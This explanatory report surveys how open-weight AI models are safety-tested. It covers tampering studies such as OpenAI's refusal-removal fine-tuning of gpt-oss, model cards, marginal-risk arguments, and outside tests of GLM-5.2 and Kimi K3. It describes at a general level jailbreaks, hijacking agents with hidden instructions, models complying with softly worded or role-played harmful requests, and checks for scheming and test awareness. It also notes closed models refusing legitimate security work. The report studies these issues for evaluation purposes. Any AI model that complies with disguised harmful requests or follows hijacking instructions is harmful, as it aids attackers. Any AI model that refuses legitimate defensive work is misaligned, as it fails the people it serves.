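A tampering evaluation can measure how much work it takes to remove a model's safeguards and what the model can do without them. Results on the first measure have been discouraging so far. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who design tamper-resistant models often report that the safeguards survive thousands of rounds of hostile training, but in other teams' tests the best defences last only several hundred. Even thousands of rounds may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer that wants to claim a low risk of misuse therefore mostly has to show that the model lacks dangerous skills even when it doesn't refuse requests.

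Testers who get a dangerous result from an altered model have shown that it has the skill, but failing to get one is weaker evidence of safety, because a better-funded or more inventive team might still succeed. Casper and colleagues add that safeguards can hold against one kind of alteration and fail against another, and that researchers have no standard set of alterations to test. A developer could pass a weak tampering evaluation by building a safeguard that blocks only the alterations the developer plans to try.

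Some developers measure refusals and skill separately, without necessarily altering the model. For several biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model grader marked whether Beam had refused, independently of whether its answer was correct. Readers can therefore see how much of a low score comes from refusals, but not how well the model would have done on the questions it refused.

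### Who reports tampering evaluations

Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most-downloaded model or model family. They looked for any mention of five kinds of safeguard suited to open-weight models.

| Safeguard | Model families that mention it, of 10 |
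|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 |

Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4 were the six families whose documentation discussed data selection. Coverage ranged from a few sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to a dedicated section for Granite 3.3. Some of it concerned later safety training, which may do less to prevent tampering than removing hazardous material before the model learns from it.

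Only gpt-oss had a tampering evaluation. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards.

Casper and colleagues also checked several image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, and found no tampering evaluations for any of them either. Altered open-weight models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

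These counts measure what developers report. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and they did not judge whether the reported safeguards worked.

A larger review for RAND, a US research institution, found a similar pattern. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They reviewed 37 open-weight model families released from 2025 through April 2026 against four criteria of their own. One family met all four, and most met none. The two reviews are not independent, since they cover some of the same months and Casper worked on both. But the RAND review extends the evidence well beyond the ten most popular developers and suggests practice had not changed much by spring 2026.

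Commitments to run such tests are also rare. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers underestimate risk when they don't test versions trained for a dangerous task. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is evidence that it did so for one release.

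### gpt-oss and its worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train the model further but could not build one as good from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods on a near-final version of the model. One copy refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and lost little general ability. Other copies had extra training in biology or hacking.

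The researchers compared the results with the "High" threshold in OpenAI's policy on severe risks and with other models. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The other models were three open-weight ones (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High". For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

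| Biology test | What it measures | gpt-oss, after biology training, against the open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Comparable to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a threat | Within noise of all three | Worse |
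| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing mistakes in unpublished protocols | Significantly better than all three | Worse |

The altered model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The claim that altered gpt-oss underperforms o3 is therefore true for OpenAI's own tests but less clearly so for SecureBio's.

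Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model improved by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The original model had refused none of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought needing so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system, but not one searching public code.

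The study also tested a process claim. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material. To see whether the halving had reduced the model's skill, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been halved in this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no substantial effect on the test results. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering greatly reduced hazardous knowledge, so the outcome may depend on how a developer filters the data.

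### How much the gpt-oss results prove

Some of the study's weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is compared with other open models. The researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss, so the comparison probably understates the other models' worst-case scores. If gpt-oss scores only slightly higher than they do under these conditions, it might not score higher if they had all received the extra training.

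The tests could also understate the danger for other reasons. The researchers had small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get further. Most of the tests also measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, as a proxy for the harmful task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for assessing misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Wallace and colleagues relied on automated tests, so they did not observe whether novices could do more with the model than without it.

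OpenAI invited outsiders to comment on the method before it ran the final experiments. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented. The ninth may be one that METR considered only partly addressed.

The review improved the evidence. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a judgment about the "High" level could depend on it. OpenAI fixed the test, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. It also added training material closer to the test and published results for a copy with only its refusals removed, so readers could tell whether the model was refusing to answer or unable to.

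METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's threshold for classifying a model as "High". It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with other models but can't check how far it was from OpenAI's threshold.

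METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its involvement is evidence about the method, not an endorsement of the decision.

OpenAI later reused the results for content-moderation models it made from gpt-oss. In *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company says the worst-case study also applies to these models because it trained them without additional biology or hacking data. This is reasonable, since the study was an attempt to find the most dangerous model that further training could produce from gpt-oss, and the new models are also products of further training. But any error in that estimate would also affect the safety claim for the new models.

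### Inkling's conclusion without the scores

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. The lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives refusal scores next to those of named rivals, which is more than most open-weight developers provide. One of the benchmarks, FORTRESS, has separate sets of adversarial and benign prompts.

| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
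|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

The models score nearly the same on StrongREJECT. On the adversarial prompts, Inkling scores higher than every other open model in the card and more than twice as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is decent evidence that Inkling resists adversarial prompts better than DeepSeek V4 Pro when both are used as released, but it does little to show which would be more useful to someone who had removed the refusals.

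Inkling's model card covers testing without safeguards in part of one sentence, which mentions that Thinking Machines Lab tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate the model's abilities with its safeguards gone. The lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) has the same wording and reaches the same conclusion, although the smaller model scored lower on the adversarial prompts, at 71.6%. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about AI, remarked that Inkling's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs.

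Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published 16 days after Inkling's release, gives a fuller account and describes three sets of internal tests. The first covered weapons and hacking, including whether the model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, both in conversation and when the model was using tools. The third covered harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, with each request paired with a similar but harmless one. The company says the Inkling models were in line with other open-weight models in all three.

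Four outside organisations also had access before release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on how the model should behave.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities related to weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

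In the fine-tuning study, the company trained versions of the models to comply with every request. It reports that these versions gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it publishes no scores for them and does not name the models it compared them with. The study may have been as thorough as OpenAI's, but readers cannot check. Such a statement would score 1 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used for social impacts.

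The model card also reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that users frame indirectly or as role-play. The company recommends that developers add filters around the model, but people who intend to misuse the model can leave the filters out.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both rely on claims of low marginal risk, which in principle is:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

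Nobody can measure either quantity directly, so developers compare test scores instead:

measured gap = score of the altered new model − score of the best model already available

If a model without its safeguards is only slightly more capable than what is already available, developers conclude that an attacker gains little from its release. This argument is strong within limits, since withholding a model doesn't protect anyone from capabilities that attackers can already download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces cheap, accessible abilities, but notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

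An attacker can download DeepSeek R1-0528, so a small gap between it and gpt-oss is direct evidence of low marginal risk. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence, because attackers don't have the refusal-free version that OpenAI used. Jailbreaking the public version takes effort, and OpenAI can watch for it and close accounts. The o3 result is more useful for placing gpt-oss below the "High" level than for showing that its release adds little risk.

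Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to use. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and give ease of fine-tuning as an example. Models can also differ in how much they cost to run. Inkling-Small scores 80.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.6% for Inkling. Its compressed version can run on one high-end chip, while Inkling's needs at least four. Comparing their scores would show only a small change, even though far more people could afford to run the smaller model. Thinking Machines Lab says it considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation and handling of images and audio would make harmful abilities easier to use, but it does not publish that analysis.

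### Whether each release raises the baseline for the next

The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of debugging laboratory protocols, skilled experts score 54%, and each new release gains 2 points on the last. The number of releases needed to match the experts is:

(54 − 40) ÷ 2 = 7

All seven developers can truthfully report that they added little, and they might even report no detectable difference. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, and with one attempt at each, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. Each 2-point gain would be too small to detect.

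The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope and considers it worst for open weights, because developers can't recall them. Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern about their own argument and warn that a series of releases could eventually reach "High" or worse.

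The baseline for comparison has changed. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1-0528. Less than a year later, the open models in Inkling's card included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both gpt-oss and Inkling may therefore be "no more dangerous than other open models" even if one is more dangerous than the other.

There is also reason to think that a model's absolute level of capability now matters. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model from July 2025, as "High" in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag applied to biology, open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026, and Inkling was released in July 2026. The estimates concern capabilities in general, so this is only a rough guide. Even so, a purely relative conclusion, such as the one in Inkling's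 model card, leaves open the most important question about weapons.

Supporters of the marginal-risk approach have a good reply, which is to limit total risk as well. In the approach described in the *International AI Safety Report*, a developer or regulator would first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then judge each addition against that limit. In the example above, a limit of 50% would stop the sixth release, even though it adds no more risk than the first. The report also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, could make the same biological knowledge less dangerous. Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues for releasing models in stages, so that defenders can prepare before the weights become public.

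The objection also doesn't apply equally to every release. A model that only matches the best available one doesn't raise the ceiling. Developers whose models do better, even slightly, are responsible for raising it. By this standard, gpt-oss raised the ceiling a little, since it did significantly better than rival open models on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI conceded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

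The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases that surpass them would need outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well below would need only simplified evaluation. This would focus effort where new abilities are most likely to appear. But here too the standard shifts. As closed models improve, more capable open models can qualify for simplified evaluation, so the scheme would also need an absolute limit.

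OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss combines a limit with a comparison, which makes it stronger than a claim about marginal risk alone. However, the limit is private, which weakens the argument. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across releases. Because new tests can make that difficult, it suggests that developers could instead share any revised thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. Thinking Machines Lab had not published a threshold when it released Inkling, but said it planned to set out the conditions under which it would stop a release.

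## What independent testers find after release

Thinking Machines Lab chose the organisations that tested Inkling before its release. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone with enough computing power can download and test it without the developer's permission. At least six outside groups tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI, which published the most detailed report, found that Z.ai's claims about coding were partly right. It also found that the model helps people attack software if the request doesn't sound malicious, a subject on which Z.ai had published no results.

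### GLM-5.2: Z.ai's results and CAISI's

Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, promotes the model's ability to code and handle long tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Z.ai's results, where available, alongside CAISI's.

| Subject | What Z.ai reported | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Strongest open model on standard benchmarks, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the strongest open-weight model, but well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test |
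| Hacking ability | No results | Probably the highest of any open-weight model, similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Resistance to hijacking | No results | Probably better than other open-weight models |
| Safeguards | No results | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit-development tasks |

In PortBench, the private coding test, models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that developers often report, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, scored within the margin of error of GLM-5.2 on both tests. Any coding lead GLM-5.2 has over DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore seems to come from hacking tasks, which CAISI counts as coding.

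CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings. It chose an 8-bit compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to its own users. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics, to check that neither the compression nor a set-up error had distorted the results. It added no filters, since people who run the model themselves have none by default.

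CAISI tested the safeguards in three ways:

- It made 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model.
- It asked sensitive questions about biology and measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct.
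- It set ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model gets a vulnerable copy of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to build an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. CAISI counted how many messages the model sent before refusing, up to 300.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious requests, with or without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered the biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. It never refused an exploit-development task.

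In a separate test, CAISI hid instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that the model was handling as an agent. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system to search for an attack tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones.

The safeguard tests are too small to rank models with similar scores. A model that complied with 3 of 30 requests could have a true compliance rate of about 2% to 27%. A model that refused none of ten exploit development tasks could have a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, which is still low enough to conclude that it usually helps with them.

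Filters also confound the comparison with US models. The US models in the safeguard tests were all closed, and CAISI left their companies' filters on, while GLM-5.2's only safeguard was its training. The comparison fairly reflects what users would encounter in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Z.ai's safety training and how much from the absence of filters. Running a US open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-120b, through the same tests would help to separate the two.

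It is also debatable whether helping with exploits is always a failure, since defenders write them too, to prove that a flaw is real. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping. CAISI did not measure how often each model declined legitimate security work, so its report can't show whether the US models were better at telling misuse from legitimate work or simply refused more.

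### Why SaferAI found no refusals

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, reached an apparently different result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

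For hacking, the wording of the tasks probably explains the difference. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI's exploit-development tasks stated no such purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none. SaferAI's result matches the exploit-development result, which would make sense if its benchmark also set technical problems without stating a malicious purpose. Gemma 4 31B likewise answered far more harmful requests when they were softly worded.

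The biology results are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of CAISI's questions than other Chinese models did, so it must have held back on some. SaferAI's tasks may have been less sensitive. The scoring may also differ. CAISI counted only "fully compliant" answers, so a vague answer would lower the model's compliance rate even if it wasn't a refusal. Nobody can settle this without seeing both sets of questions.

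Differences in how the testers accessed the model don't explain well why SaferAI saw fewer refusals than CAISI. CAISI, which tested the downloaded weights, warns that tests through Z.ai's own service could give different results, especially on safeguards. But a company normally adds filters to its service, which would produce more refusals. If SaferAI used Z.ai's service, it should have seen at least as many refusals as CAISI did, unless the service ran a different version of the model or gave it more permissive standing instructions. If SaferAI saw no refusals there, then Z.ai's filters, if it had any, did not stop these tasks even where the company could have enforced them.

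### Kimi K3 and the gap with closed models

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The benchmark gives partial credit for steps towards a full attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20.

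The two institutes also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average attempt by GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the average attempt by Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish how reliably it can do this, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty.

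Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. UK AISI and CAISI did not compare their results with Moonshot's own claims, although CAISI had made that comparison for Z.ai. They call the assessment preliminary, and they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

For such estimates, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit all the results:

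probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that solved a certain task 50% of the time would solve it 91% of the time with 400 more points. This lets CAISI compare models that were given different sets of tests. But the method treats ability as a single quantity, so it can hide that a model is good at one kind of hacking and poor at another.

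The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures in months how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

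| | Z.ai | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the comparison covers | Coding | Hacking | Hacking |
| Closest Claude model to GLM-5.2 | Between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long attacks |

Z.ai's claim about coding doesn't contradict the institutes' findings about hacking, but a reader who used it to judge how well the model could hack would have overestimated the model's ability.

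Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap may have widened, but the two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that it has.

Price differences make the comparison more worrying. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek did not get as far in the attack.

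### DeepSeek's models

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, from September 2025, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. DeepSeek's release documents for R1 and the later V3.2 contained little that readers could compare with this finding.

More recent results for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from reports on other models. In CAISI's tests for the GLM-5.2 report, V4 Pro was one of the models that seemed easier to hijack. AISI reports that V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, usually those that involved figuring out how a compiled program works, but testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Measuring refusal rates with only one attempt per request would not reveal this weakness.

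### What open weights make easier for testers

SaferAI's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.7 shows one advantage of open weights. A closed model's safeguards can prevent outsiders from measuring what it can do. CAISI avoided this problem with US models by testing non-public versions that had the companies' filters switched off. It did not need special access to test GLM-5.2.

Testers can also keep the exact file they tested, whereas a company can change or retire a model it hosts, making old results impossible to repeat. Testers can run sensitive questions without sending them to the developer, and they can try many attacks without having an account closed.

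People can also use the weights to study how a model works internally. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an EU code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators access that includes the model's activations (the internal signals it produces while processing text) and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can record its activations and make a version that does not refuse requests. AISI says that some of its safety research depends on having the weights.

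The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI planned to run its fuller comparison once it could download the weights.

But outside testers have not made full use of these advantages. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI did not try to optimise the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Neither report is therefore a tampering evaluation like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. This omission matters more for biology than for hacking. GLM-5.2 seldom refused hacking requests unless they were openly malicious, and for biology CAISI measured how willing the model was to answer but not whether its answers were right.

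Cost is another obstacle. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it on high-end data-centre chips. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests by a private security company that also ran its own copy. A small university group might have to rent access to someone else's copy and trust the provider about which version it was and whether it had filters.

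### Private tests and rival testers

Much of CAISI's evidence comes from private tests, including the hacking requests, the biology questions, PortBench and the hijacking test. As with OpenAI's in-house prompts, outsiders can't repeat these tests, though keeping them private protects them from contamination. CAISI also doesn't say how many biology questions it asked.

Public tests provide a partial check. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in its joint assessment with the UK. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published a figure of 24.4% when it launched GLM-5.3 in August. The similar scores suggest that nobody is badly misreporting the result. But the gap of about three points is larger than CAISI's stated error of 0.9, so differences in set-up may matter more than chance.

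CAISI is also a US government body testing models from a rival country's companies, which gives it a possible motive to make them look unsafe or behind. Some of its choices count against such a bias. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower, and it reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. The UK institute's tests of hacking ability gave similar results, although the UK is a US ally and the two bodies work together. The greater risk of bias is in what CAISI chooses to test and which models it compares. Readers could easily take the contrast between "US models" and "PRC models" to be only between countries, when it is also between closed and open models.

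Companies that test other companies' models can have a commercial interest in the results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and sells access to Claude, so it benefits from this result. The finding may still be correct, and others can test it because the weights are public. CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to public jailbreaks. Z.ai's newer model may have weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have used better attacks.

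Findings are more convincing when parties with opposing interests agree on them. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the new model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had published a result about a dangerous ability, which gave outsiders something to check.

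### Which models get tested, and when

Testers concentrate on a few famous models. CAISI, Anthropic, Japan's institute and Irregular all assessed GLM-5.3. Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Most of the Chinese models that SemiAnalysis reviewed had no safety disclosure from their developers, and few of them are likely to get as much outside attention as GLM-5.3.

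Testing the leading models makes sense for finding out how dangerous open-weight models have become. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the open-weight model most capable at hacking. But a less capable model can still give bad advice to someone at risk of self-harm, and nearly all of these tests are about hacking. Reuel and colleagues found that academic researchers cover more of the other harms, often in detail. Even so, outside testers may never examine a model that doesn't interest them.

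Independent results also arrive at different times, which can mislead readers. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had results for GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that both found it on a par with leading US models at investigating security incidents or finding vulnerabilities. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the release, published it after 31, and judged the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The companies tested narrower skills, so both findings could be right, but people who read only the early results would have had a more favorable view of the model for several weeks.

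By the time CAISI published, people had been downloading GLM-5.2 for a month. Closed models have flaws too, and The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that work across many kinds of request. The companies that run those models can fix the flaws for every user, but Z.ai can't replace the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already have. For those copies, outside results mainly help people decide whether to use the model and which filters to add, and help defenders understand what attackers can now do.

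Testing models before their weights are public would make the results more useful. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Kimi K3 assessment came four days before Moonshot released the weights. Four days is little time to retrain a model. Z.ai planned about two weeks of testing by selected security partners before it released the weights of GLM-5.3.

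## Hub rules, licences and modified copies

Most people get open-weight models from a hub, so a hub could ask developers to support their safety claims before anyone downloads the weights. Hugging Face does not ask for this. It recommends that developers document a model's limitations, and it can remove harmful models, but its documentation describes no check on whether a safety claim is true.

Licences do little to make up for this. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use the model for almost anything. When someone modifies a model, the original safety claim can end up on the modified model's page even though nobody has tested the new version.

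### What Hugging Face asks for

Hugging Face leaves nearly all documentation to the developer, while its rules on harmful content are binding.

| Item | Status | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Recommended | Developers can leave out any section |
| Limitations and biases | Recommended | Free text |
| Tests for harm to society | Optional | Free text, with or without figures |
| Link to the original model | Recommended for modified copies | A header field that uploaders can leave blank |
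| Benchmark scores | Optional | Anyone can propose them |
| Access requests | Off by default | Approval is automatic unless the developer changes the setting |
| Content policy | Binding | Hugging Face can remove models and suspend accounts |

The model card's header has a field for the model's carbon emissions but no dedicated field for safety tests. The closest option Hugging Face describes is a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a warning before they see the model card.

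Hugging Face advises developers to restrict access to models with "dual-use concerns", but developers have to turn the restriction on themselves. By default, Hugging Face then grants access to anyone who shares their personal information, so the restriction records who downloaded the model but doesn't screen them.

Hugging Face's feature for benchmark scores, which the company still calls a work in progress, comes closest to checking a claim. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that a developer adds a small file naming the benchmark, the task and the score, and can also include the date, the test settings and a link to the records. The score then appears on the model's page, sometimes with a badge. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard tool called Inspect AI.

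A verified score is good evidence that the model got that result, but it doesn't show that the benchmark was sound or that the developer also published its worst results. Hugging Face has to approve each benchmark, and the examples in its documentation (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K) test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The feature could support safety claims if developers used it for safety benchmarks.

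A "community" badge means that someone proposed the score and the developer has not yet accepted it, but the score may still be the developer's own. For example, in *Add community evaluation results for SWE-BENCH_VERIFIED*, nielsr, who works for Hugging Face, used an automated request to add "community-provided" scores to a model's page, taking them from the model card already there. Nielsr disclosed the source, but a visitor who saw only the badge could easily mistake the scores for the results of an independent test.

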